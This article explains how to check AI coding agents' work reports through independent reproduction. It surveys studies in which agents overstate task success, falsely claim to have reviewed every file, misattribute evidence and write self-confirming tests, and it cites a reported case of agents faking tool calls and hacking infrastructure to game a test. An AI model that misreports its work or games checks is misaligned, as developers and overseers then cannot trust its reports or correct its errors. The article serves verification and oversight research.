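# Independent reproduction as a check on the claims of AI coding agents

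## What a coding agent reports and what would count as checking it

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and carries out a software task over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. When the agent stops, it writes a work report that describes what it did and what the result was. Independent reproduction tests whether that report is true by having someone other than the agent repeat the run and see whether they get the same result.

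Such reports cover a growing share of software work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports it sampled.

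### One task, from request to report

Suppose a small theatre sells tickets through its own website. A customer buys three tickets at €20 each, returns one, and receives a refund of €60 instead of €20. The theatre's developer asks the agent to fix the refund bug.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and checking the result. Here the agent searches the code for the word "refund", opens the file it finds, and works out that the program sends the payment company the total for the whole order. It changes the line so that the program sends the price of the returned ticket instead. It then runs some commands, reads the output, and perhaps edits again. A longer task can take dozens of such actions. At the end, the agent "hands back something it believes works", as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* puts it, along with a short message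 saying that it reproduced the refund bug, the fix works, all tests pass, and the new version is running on staging.

That message holds four claims, a claim being one checkable statement in a work report. Checking them takes some vocabulary.

Developers keep their code in a system that stores each saved state, called a revision, under a unique commit identifier such as 4f2a9c1. In the theatre example, 4f2a9c1 is the faulty code and 9be07d3 is the code after the agent's change. A build turns a revision's code and the outside libraries it depends on into a program that can run. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the outcome with the expected one. If the agent adds a test that buys three tickets, returns one and expects a refund of 20, it should be a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on 4f2a9c1 and passes on 9be07d3.

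To avoid moving real money, the test calls a mock, a stand-in for the payment company's service that returns preset responses. Suppose the mock returns "refund accepted" for any amount. If the real service counts in cents but the agent's new line sends the ticket price in euros, the test passes, but a real customer owed 20 euros would get 20 cents. This is a simulated check, one in which an imitation replaces a part that matters to the claim.

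An environment is a machine with its operating system, libraries and settings, and a clean environment is a fresh one that holds only what the written instructions list. Continuous integration, or CI, is a service that builds and tests each change automatically, outside the author's machine. Agents often deliver their work as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the project's main code. CI normally tests the change at this stage, and human reviewers read it. Staging is a private copy of the website on which the theatre tries out changes, and production is the website that customers use.

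### Why the report is often all that anyone reads

Many developers hand over a task and work on something else until it is done. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent's report then becomes the main account of what changed, for the developer and any later agent that picks up the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched agents live. Several skimmed the agent's summary of its changes or relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, so the interviews show that these habits exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

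Survey results are more mixed. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Some 56% inspected diffs, the lists of lines that a change adds and removes, and only 20% logged or audited what the agent had done.

Many agent-written pull requests also have no public record of review, though studies disagree on whether this is more common than for human ones. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In the projects where they could compare the two, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, against 35% of the human ones. Among the reviewed pull requests in those projects, people alone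 handled 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, reports no review comments on 50% of agent pull requests and 38% of human ones. Someone may read a change without leaving a trace, so these counts of unreviewed pull requests overstate how many go unread.

### Three grades of evidence

An agent's bare statement is the weakest support for a claim, because a language model can write "All tests pass" whether or not any test has run.

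Supplied evidence, such as pasted test output, a screenshot or a log, is somewhat better than an assertion. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to ask for evidence instead of assertions because reviewing it is faster than repeating the check. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presents the agent's citations of terminal logs and test outputs as verifiable evidence of its actions. Such evidence is useful, since pasted output that shows a failure will expose a careless claim that all tests pass. But readers are still relying on the agent's word until they know where the evidence came from. The agent may have written the text without running anything, taken it from an earlier revision, or left out the lines that mattered.

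Two cases from Yang and colleagues show how real output can mislead. In one, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting faults, and filtered the output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." The line was genuine, but Biome can print it alongside error messages, and a later check found a formatting fault. In the other, an agent submitted a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was for an older commit. The old program was still running and the new build had not started. A developer who asked either agent for proof could have received a true line of output and still not learned of the problem.

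A record's origin is better when the tool writes it rather than the model. Claude Code saves every message, command and result to a file, and GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a permanent link from each of that agent's commits to the log behind it. Such a log can show whether a command ran and what it returned, but not whether the command was a good check. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, therefore want reviewers to see whether the project or the agent wrote each check, and whether the agent changed it between runs. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving a failing test before the fix begins and blocking the agent from editing it. It calls a pass on such a test "proof the bug is gone", which is too strong, because in the theatre example a locked test with the permissive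 mock would still pass while the customer got 20 cents.

The strongest grade is an outside observation, in which someone other than the agent sees the result happen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses "verifiable" to mean that evidence outside the model's own narrative can settle the matter. Under the rule in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), an agent's own report can move work no further than "outcome ready", and only independently observed evidence can complete it.

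For the theatre's four claims, the difference looks like this:

| The agent's statement | Evidence the agent could supply | An outside observation |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduced the bug | Pasted output with a €60 refund | A colleague returns one ticket on revision 4f2a9c1 and gets €60 |
| The fix works | A screenshot of the refund page showing €20 | The colleague repeats the return on 9be07d3 and reads the amount in the theatre's test account at the payment company |
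| All tests pass | A pasted test summary | CI runs the project's tests on 9be07d3 |
| The new version is on staging | A line reading "deployment succeeded" | The colleague looks up which revision the staging site is running |

### The three conditions of independent reproduction

Independent reproduction means that a different party gets the claimed result again, on a fixed revision and in conditions that match the claim. A colleague who opens the staging site and finds that it loads has not reproduced a claim about refunds, because that observation doesn't bear on refunds. Jarmak asks for something close to a fixed revision and matching conditions when she ties every verdict to the version of the software, the version of the checking program and the environment of the run.

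A different party is a colleague or CI service whose run the agent neither performed nor could alter. A CI service qualifies only if the agent has not written or edited the tests or the files that specify what the service runs. GitHub warns reviewers to look closely at any change an agent proposes to those files. By default, GitHub's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, so a pull request that shows no failures may not have been tested.

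Pinning the revision means recording the commit identifier and running only that code. This would have immediately exposed the false "deployed and healthy" report, because the commit identifier in the health result differed from that of the fix.

How closely the conditions of a check must match real use depends on what the agent claimed. If it claimed that "all tests pass", running the project's tests in a clean environment, mocks included, is enough, because the claim is only about the tests. If it claimed that the refund fix works, the check needs a run in which the payment company's own service, or its official test version, receives the refund amount. Checking a claim about production requires the production configuration. If the build fails because a library is missing, the run is inconclusive, because it never reached the refund.

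Reproduction tests only whether a stated result occurs, so a successful one should not be taken as a broader endorsement of the software. A colleague who sees €20 arrive still doesn't know whether the new code is readable, whether the change broke ticket exchanges, or whether the theatre ought to keep a booking fee. Nor does the colleague learn whether the request itself was right. If the theatre's terms rule out returning single tickets, the agent has correctly built a feature that should not have been requested. An agent can also leave a task unfinished and report that accurately, in which case every claim reproduces even though the customer still gets €60.

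### Reading the code, reading the log, asking again

Three common habits resemble reproduction but serve different purposes. Reading the code is the oldest, and it catches things that no run will, such as a clumsy design or a change nobody requested. But a reader is only predicting what the program will do. The theatre's corrected line looks right to anyone who does not know that the payment company counts in cents. The programmer Willison (2026) advises never assuming that generated code works until someone or something has executed it. Practitioners seem to agree only in part. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who gave more priority to running a change on their own machine when an AI had written it. Yet 55% also counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, against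 28.5% for a human-written one.

Rereading the agent's log gives a reviewer useful information. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers material from the log as well as the diff for 339 pieces of agent-written code. With each of four ways of presenting this material, the reviewers found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems. The gain is modest, and the reviewer still depends on a run that the agent chose and carried out. Raw logs are also often too long to read during a review, as Estes and colleagues note, and even a test recorded as passing may not have exercised the change.

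Asking the agent whether it is sure takes the least effort, but Zhu and Cai reject this as verification because the same model supplies both the claim and the confirmation. Anthropic suggests asking a fresh copy of the model to refute the work, which keeps the first copy's reasoning out of the check. But if the second copy only reads the diff, it does no more than any other code reader. To reproduce anything, it has to run the program under the three conditions.

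Questioning an agent sometimes brings out the truth. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent told a user that its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new routine discarded every instruction to the database, because each one began with a comment. The restart, a small reproduction by the user, prompted this correction. The researchers built their catalogue of false claims from exchanges in which the agent conceded its error, so it cannot show how often an agent repeats a false claim when asked again.

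## How often agents' reports are wrong, and in what ways

Yang and colleagues drew their catalogue of admitted errors from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions between agents and open-source developers who chose to let a tool log their work on public repositories. Tang, Chen and colleagues had already searched SWE-chat and a second collection, 20,574 sessions in all, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent did (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). They found 16,118 such moments, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work.

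Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 annotations of misreporting in that material. They kept only cases in which the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared the resulting 395 claims with each session's record of edits, commands and output. For 56 claims, they could not tell from the record what had happened. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339.

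They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it asserts more than those records support. An unfaithful claim can therefore be true. The agent that reported "All clean" based its claim on a filtered line of Biome output, which could not show that the code was free of faults. The claim would have been unfaithful even if the code had none.

### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

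| Category | Claims, out of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form, but other controls on the same page still used the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added four and the total was 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent explained that a tool prints no completion message in its trial mode, and the user produced a trial run that contained the message |
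| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent edited a list on a settings page and reported the change as if it had edited a different part of the interface |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Agents overstated success in three ways, sometimes more than one in the same claim. In 110 claims, the agent declared a job complete when a required part was missing, as with the form in the table. In 71, the promised behaviour failed under a condition the promise covered. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. But the web page sent its own limit of 100 with each search, so the service never used the new default.

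In 56 claims, the agent did something real and treated it as proof of a further result. One example is the case of the missing database tables, described in the previous section. The agent had added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and the calls were visible in the diff. But the routine discarded its own instructions, so it created nothing. Confirming that the agent had made the edit would not have tested the claim, which was about the edit's effect.

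These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users tend to notice a broken feature as soon as they try it, but they may never revisit a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

### How many reports contain one

To measure how often reports are wrong, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each session that had a usable one, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the records that preceded it, whether or not a user had complained, and another verified the result. They did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test for it.

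They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

The 37% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim (162 reports). A typical report makes several claims, so the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower. In 409 of the reports, which the researchers also used to test an automatic detector, 2,356 claims could be checked against the records, nearly six per report. The detector's published error rates imply that roughly a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

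The sample also contains no company's private code, and developers who volunteer to publish their sessions may not be typical. Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful if the records were not enough to settle it, so the true share of unfaithful claims in these reports could be higher. They present the figure as a description of the reports they sampled, not as an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole.

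It is hard to tell whether misreporting is becoming more common. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they sent, but a growing share of their objections concerned misreporting. Because objections became rarer overall, that growing share doesn't necessarily mean there were more false reports. The increase was also not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately.

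### What it takes to sort out a false claim

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the user's challenge onward. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. In a tenth of the cases, the recorded time exceeded 32 minutes.

That time covers the agent's responses and the commands it ran, including repairs the work may have needed anyway. It excludes the time the user spent reading, testing or writing the next message, so it is a poor measure of how much of a person's time a false claim takes up.

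Even a small error can spread into other records. In the case of the miscounted task list, the user asked how 6 pending tasks had become 14. The agent recounted and got 10, but the wrong total was already in a status file. The agent had to correct the file through a pull request, and the user then had to fetch the updated code.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages drawn from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report. None of these figures includes the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, such as the time a developer might spend on a fault weeks after an agent reported it fixed.

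### Reviews that skipped files

Real sessions show what developers run into, but a researcher who studies them afterwards can't always establish what the agent should have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by setting the tasks themselves. Their test, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. It has five scenarios:

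- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a set of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

The researchers tested 12 models, eight commercial and four with openly available weights. Each commercial model ran in its maker's own command-line program, and the open models ran in Claude Code. Every model attempted every scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three that involved code. This left 1,140 runs. Each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was large enough to hold all the files in any scenario. In their instructions, the researchers did not press the agents to hide anything, and they asked each agent to explain how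 it had scoped its review.

To find out what an agent had read, the researchers searched the transcript of its actions for lines that occur in only one file. They counted a file as opened if even one such line appeared in the output of the agent's commands. This rule is generous, since an agent could get credit for a 200-line file after seeing one line. They then gave another language model the agent's brief, its final message, and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. That model classified the message as claiming a complete review, disclosing the unopened files, or not mentioning them.

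Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 213 it did not mention the unopened files, and in the remaining 152 it disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues class the first two groups as misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

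In one run of the security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files but told the user "I read the full service source" and listed the parts of the program it had covered. The researchers had planted four defects in the code: the service kept full payment-card numbers and returned them to callers, stored business partners' bank details without encryption, issued statement download links that never expired, and logged users' password-reset links. Three of the four files with these defects were among the 59 the agent never opened, and its brief mentioned none of the defects. In another run of the same audit, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of all 100 files and reported all four defects.

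An agent could also mislead without saying anything false. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had not opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 told the user in one proof review that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had left unread.

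Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claim did not itself cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed the most, at 76.8%, but their users knew that files were left to check.

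Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they delegate. In another 1,200 runs across six of the models, they told the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents (further copies that each take part of the task) in half the runs and not to delegate in the other half. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, because many more of the reviews were complete.

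The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding, and they say simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The high rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. But the test misses some false claims because its rule for counting a file as opened is generous. One agent that said it had read all 240 proofs had seen 57% of their lines, and its review still counted as complete.

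### Agents that did run their tests

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a study of ordinary programming tasks, gives a much more favourable picture of one common claim. Dhuri gave four agents a series of small web applications to extend, each with a three-step task. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. He mainly wanted to know whether a rules file, a page of standing instructions that an agent reads before it starts, controls what the agent does. He ran the tasks with no file, with a rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length. He also wrote tests for each task and kept them where the agents could not read them.

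The main tasks produced 504 usable steps, and in 440 of them the agent claimed that its tests passed. For Claude Code and Codex CLI, Dhuri could see from the logs which commands the agents had run. These two agents had run the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. He found no case in which an agent claimed that its tests passed while the application's original tests failed.

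He did confirm 13 over-claims, cases in which an agent declared the task complete while fewer than half of his hidden tests passed. Eleven came from Codex CLI working under the rules file. One rule in that file was that any operation a caller might repeat, such as a payment, must require an idempotency key, which is a label the caller attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and not carry it out twice. Another rule was that the agent must do exactly what the task asked and nothing more.

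Codex CLI applied the first rule to operations for which the task did not specify an idempotency key. In one step it built a feature for issuing access keys to other programs, made the idempotency key compulsory, and reported that all 17 tests passed. They did pass, because the agent had written them to match its reading of the rules. Dhuri's three hidden tests did not supply an idempotency key, and only one passed. He accepts that the agent's reading is defensible given the file's wording.

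The 11 over-claims are also not all independent. They come from four applications, and in each one the agent made the choice in the first step and carried it into the later steps. The other two over-claims came from a separate set of tasks in which a file recommended a software package that did not exist. In one of these two, the agent said it had implemented the functions but also disclosed that its own tests were failing.

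Dhuri alone judged all the messages. His threshold was also lenient, because an agent that declared success with exactly half of the hidden tests failing did not count as over-claiming.

### Why these figures do not give one rate

In a fifth study, the rate varied widely even though one researcher applied the same idea throughout. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for runs in which an agent claimed success although the final state of the system showed that the task had failed. This happened in 45 to 48% of failures in simulated customer-service tasks where only the agent could act on the system, and in 3% in telephone-support tasks where the customer could act as well. Among coding agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, it happened in 75.8% of the runs that ended with an explicit statement about success.

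| Study | Work the agents did | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real tasks from open-source developers | Reports with at least one claim that the records contradict or do not support | 37% of 435 reports |
| Tang and colleagues | Real tasks from open-source developers | Misreporting that a developer objected to | 23% of 16,118 objections |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews of 100 to 519 files | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | 80% of 774 incomplete runs, or 55% of all 1,140 |
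| Dhuri | Small programming tasks | Completion claimed with under half of the hidden tests passing | 5% of 209 completion claims in the main tasks |
| Advani | Simulated service tasks and apps | Success claimed on a task that had failed | 3% to 76%, depending on the setting |

Much of the spread in reported rates comes from differences in the denominator. Smyth and colleagues' 80% excludes every run in which the agent opened all the files. The agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of all runs. That is close to Yang and colleagues' 37%, but the two numbers measure different things.

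The definitions also cover different errors. Smyth and colleagues check whether the agent did the work it reported, so the claim about the database tables would have passed, since the agent did add the calls. Dhuri's hidden tests would catch that error if one of them looked for the tables, but no such test can show that a reviewer skipped 59 files. Yang and colleagues' method could catch both errors, but not necessarily Codex CLI's extra requirement, because the agent's records supported its statement that its own tests passed.

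The tasks probably matter just as much. Dhuri's applications each had about 60 to 120 lines in their main file, and an agent could run a test and see immediately that something was broken. An agent reviewing 519 documents gets no error message if it fails to open one. Dhuri also used newer versions of Claude and GPT than Smyth and colleagues did, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from better models and how much from easier tasks. A developer who wants to know how often their own agent's reports are wrong would have to check a sample of them on their own kind of task.

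### Possible causes, and the question of intent

The best-established cause is the ambiguous instruction in Dhuri's study, because he varied the instructions and kept the tasks the same. Codex CLI passed 99% of the hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file and 68% with the rules file. It misread the instruction and built the wrong thing, and the tests it wrote could not reveal the mistake because they were based on the same misreading. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the same file.

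The evidence for real sessions is much more limited. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the logs in 48% of the misreporting episodes. They suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure, but they did not test this.

Smyth and colleagues develop the same idea. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that a grader scored highly. If the grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work, a convincing summary may score as well as the work itself, and admitting a gap may score lower. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from saying it was finished, and the difference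 would appear only on longer jobs.

The first explanation has some support. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. That result suggests the benefits of this training did not carry over to long reviews, though it can't show how those models would have behaved without the training.

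Some false reports may have a more ordinary cause. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single proof containing a planted error. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers' suggested interpretation is that it recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text it had been given.

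None of these findings shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Deception means saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it, and these studies did not measure what the agents believed. The agent that misjudged the database routine may have been wrong about its own code. A claim to have read 100 files after opening 41 is harder to explain as a mistake about the outside world, since the agent's own record contradicted it. But the model may have produced the usual closing sentence of a review without consulting that record. Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that requires no judgement about intent, and Dhuri does not infer intent either.

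Agents have tampered with evidence in at least one other setting. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Such an extreme case is weak evidence of how often routine work reports involve deceit, but it shows why a checker should prefer a record that the agent could not have altered.

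## Fixing the claim, the version and the environment before testing

Before testing, a checker has to work out exactly what the agent claimed, which revision the claim is about and what kind of machine the test needs. A checker who skips this may carefully test the wrong version and get a convincing result about code the claim doesn't cover.

### Splitting the report into single claims

The checker first rewrites the report as a list of sentences, each of which one observation could confirm or refute. The theatre's agent made this easy by listing four results, but many reports are shorter. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to bring a pull request up to date. It merged the necessary changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed (uploaded) the result to GitHub and reported "Done."

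That word covered at least four claims: the agent had merged the changes, the tests passed, the result was on GitHub, and the pull request now contained it. Only the last was false. The pull request took its code from the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to the main copy. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. Someone who had written out the last claim would have known to check the pull request rather than the tests or the upload.

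Some reports join separate claims with "and". "Deployed and healthy" means that the new version is running and that the service responds normally. A healthy response supports only the second claim. If a report is too vague to split, the tester can take the detail from the original request. For example, if the theatre's developer asked for refunds to work both online and at the box office, "refunds fixed" becomes two claims.

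Yang and colleagues suggest that agents accompany any claim of success with the revision, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unchecked. A checker can write these four headings beside each claim and use the gaps to decide what to find out first. Yang and colleagues also advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that decide what people merge, deploy or build on. A false statement that a fix has shipped can leave customers with the bug, while a wrong file count may do no harm.

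### Asking the system that owns the fact

For most claims about the state of the software, one system holds the authoritative record. The version control system holds the commits, the database holds the tables, and the cloud provider's control plane (the service through which customers manage their machines) holds the current settings. Jarmak argues that confirmation should come from the system that owns the state, because a second paraphrase of the agent's report adds no independent evidence. She also advises teams to decide in advance which record settles each fact. If a task list marks a database change as complete but the database lacks the new column, the team should rely on the database.

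Jarmak relays a developer's account of what happens otherwise. An agent resumed a task left by an earlier attempt. It found a nearly completed task list and a working folder with no uncommitted edits, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task done. Neither attempt had changed anything. The list and the clean folder seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same failed attempt. Comparing the commit identifiers from before and after the work would have shown no new revision.

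For the theatre, the common claims and the observations they need look like this:

| The agent's claim | System that owns the fact | Read-only query | Answer that confirms the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fix is committed" | The shared code repository | Look up commit 9be07d3 and the lines it changes | The commit exists there and contains the new refund line |
| "The fix is in the pull request" | The site that hosts the pull request | List the pull request's commits and its merge time, if any | 9be07d3 is on the list |
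| "The database is migrated" | The database that the claim names | List the columns of the refunds table | The new column is there, with the right type |
| "The setting is changed" | The cloud control plane | Read back the current setting | The new value |
| "The new version is deployed" | The running service | Ask which revision it is running | 9be07d3 |
| "All tests pass" | The CI service, or a clean machine | Read the test results for 9be07d3, or run the tests if there are none | The full set of tests ran on 9be07d3 and none failed |

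Each query can give a misleading result. A commit may exist only in the agent's own copy of the code, so the colleague has to look in the shared repository. Some projects squash a pull request into one new commit when they merge it. This gives the fix a new identifier, so the colleague has to search the main code for the changed line instead. A database migration, a script that changes a database's structure, may have run on staging but not on production. Jarmak would also have the checker read the migration script and try it on an isolated database, because a column can be present even if the script mishandles existing data.

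A lookup is enough to check most of the claims in the table. "All tests pass" may need a fresh run, and "the fix works" always needs one, since no system records whether customers would get the right refund.

The queries should be read-only. If the colleague reruns the deployment command to make sure that the new version is on staging, it will be there whether or not the agent had deployed it, and nobody can then tell whether the agent's report was true. Jarmak recommends that agents also work from read-only accounts by default, with a separate, narrow permission for each kind of change. A read-only account suits a checker too, who needs to see the running revision, the logs and the settings but has no reason to start a deployment.

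### True observations about the wrong version

The colleague next records the commit identifier for each claim. A branch name such as "main" is not precise enough, because it refers to the newest commit on that branch, which changes whenever somebody adds one. Software that spans several repositories needs one identifier per repository.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a project's release workflow, the automated steps that publish a new version. The agent pushed the fix to the pull request's branch and told the user that it was "already on that PR." But the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix. A merge includes only the commits on the branch at that moment, so the merged code didn't have the fix, and anyone who published a release from that code would have used the old workflow. A user who opened the branch would have seen the fix and might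 reasonably have believed the report. Comparing the merge time with the commit time would have shown that the report was wrong.

The false report that production was "deployed and healthy" went wrong in a similar way, because the healthy result came from an older commit. A health check usually tests only whether a program responds, and many systems keep the old version running until the new one is ready. A check made too early will therefore tend to pass whatever the state of the fix. It is safer to query the service until it reports the new revision, and only then check its health.

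Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims, 12 of which credited real work or results to the wrong version. This error was fairly uncommon, but it is hard to spot because the evidence is genuine.

Under Jarmak's rule, a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake after commit 9be07d3 has passed CI, CI has to run again on the new commit. Anyone who skips that run because the change seems too small to matter is predicting the result instead of testing it. The rule also covers other people's changes. If two colleagues merge their own work while the agent is testing, nobody has tested the combined code. Jarmak gives the example of tests that pass on a revision three merges old.

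### Rebuilding from the written instructions alone

An agent's machine gathers things that no instructions mention, such as a library from an earlier task, a setting that the agent typed in by hand, or a file that it never committed. The program may depend on any of them. Rebuilding in a clean environment exposes that dependence, because the program fails when the missing piece isn't there. For the theatre's website, the colleague would work through these steps:

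1. Start a fresh container (an isolated system that behaves much like a separate machine) with the operating system and programming language that the instructions name.
2. Download revision 9be07d3 from the shared repository. Copying the agent's working folder would bring its leftovers along.
3. Follow the project's README, the file that explains how to install and run it, and type nothing that it doesn't list.
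4. Save the output, along with a list of every library now on the machine and its version.
5. If a command fails, write down the command and the error before fixing anything.

The last step matters because each repair changes what the colleague is testing. If the build stops because a library is missing and the colleague adds it, the claim that the project builds from its instructions has already failed. The colleague can still test the refund claim on the repaired setup, as long as the record mentions the repair. Passwords and access keys are an exception to the rule about typing nothing extra, because they don't belong in a repository. Good instructions name the ones each person has to supply.

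Projects usually have a manifest that lists the libraries their code uses directly. Those libraries depend on others, which the package manager (the program that installs libraries) fetches automatically. A lock file records the exact version of every library installed. Without one, the same instructions can install newer versions a month later, and the colleague's result may differ from the agent's even though nobody changed the code.

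### How often clean rebuilds fail

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, December 2025) measured how often a project written by an agent runs on a clean machine. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which produced 300 projects: 120 in Python, 105 in JavaScript and 75 in Java. The prompts asked for everything needed to reproduce the project, including all libraries and their versions. The researchers reset an Ubuntu machine to the same 91 packages before each attempt and counted a project as a success only if it ran without any repair.

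Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. The count is strict, since the 95 failures include 14 projects that started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to be fully functional. The other 81 needed repairs or couldn't run at all. Manual debugging took an average of 15 minutes per failed project.

Missing libraries caused only 10 of the 95 failures, despite the study's emphasis on them. Faults in the code itself, such as wrong file paths or variables with no starting value, caused another 50, and 16 projects were too malformed to process. A clean rebuild is therefore useful even when the list of libraries is complete, because it is often the first time anyone other than the agent has run the program.

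The study's best-known figure is harder to use. Vangala and colleagues report that projects needed on average 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as the agents had declared, with a typical project declaring 3 and loading 37. That figure averages multipliers of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java. A chart in the same paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5, and they don't reconcile the two sets. A large multiplier also doesn't mean that someone had to find the other 34 packages by hand, because the package manager installs most of them automatically.

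Vangala and Malik (2026) followed this up with a larger and more careful study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. They gave three agents 50 tasks in each of four languages and ran each of the resulting 600 projects in a fresh container that held little more than the tools for its language. None of the tasks needed an outside service. When a project failed, the researchers gave the agent the error and allowed it up to ten attempts to repair the project.

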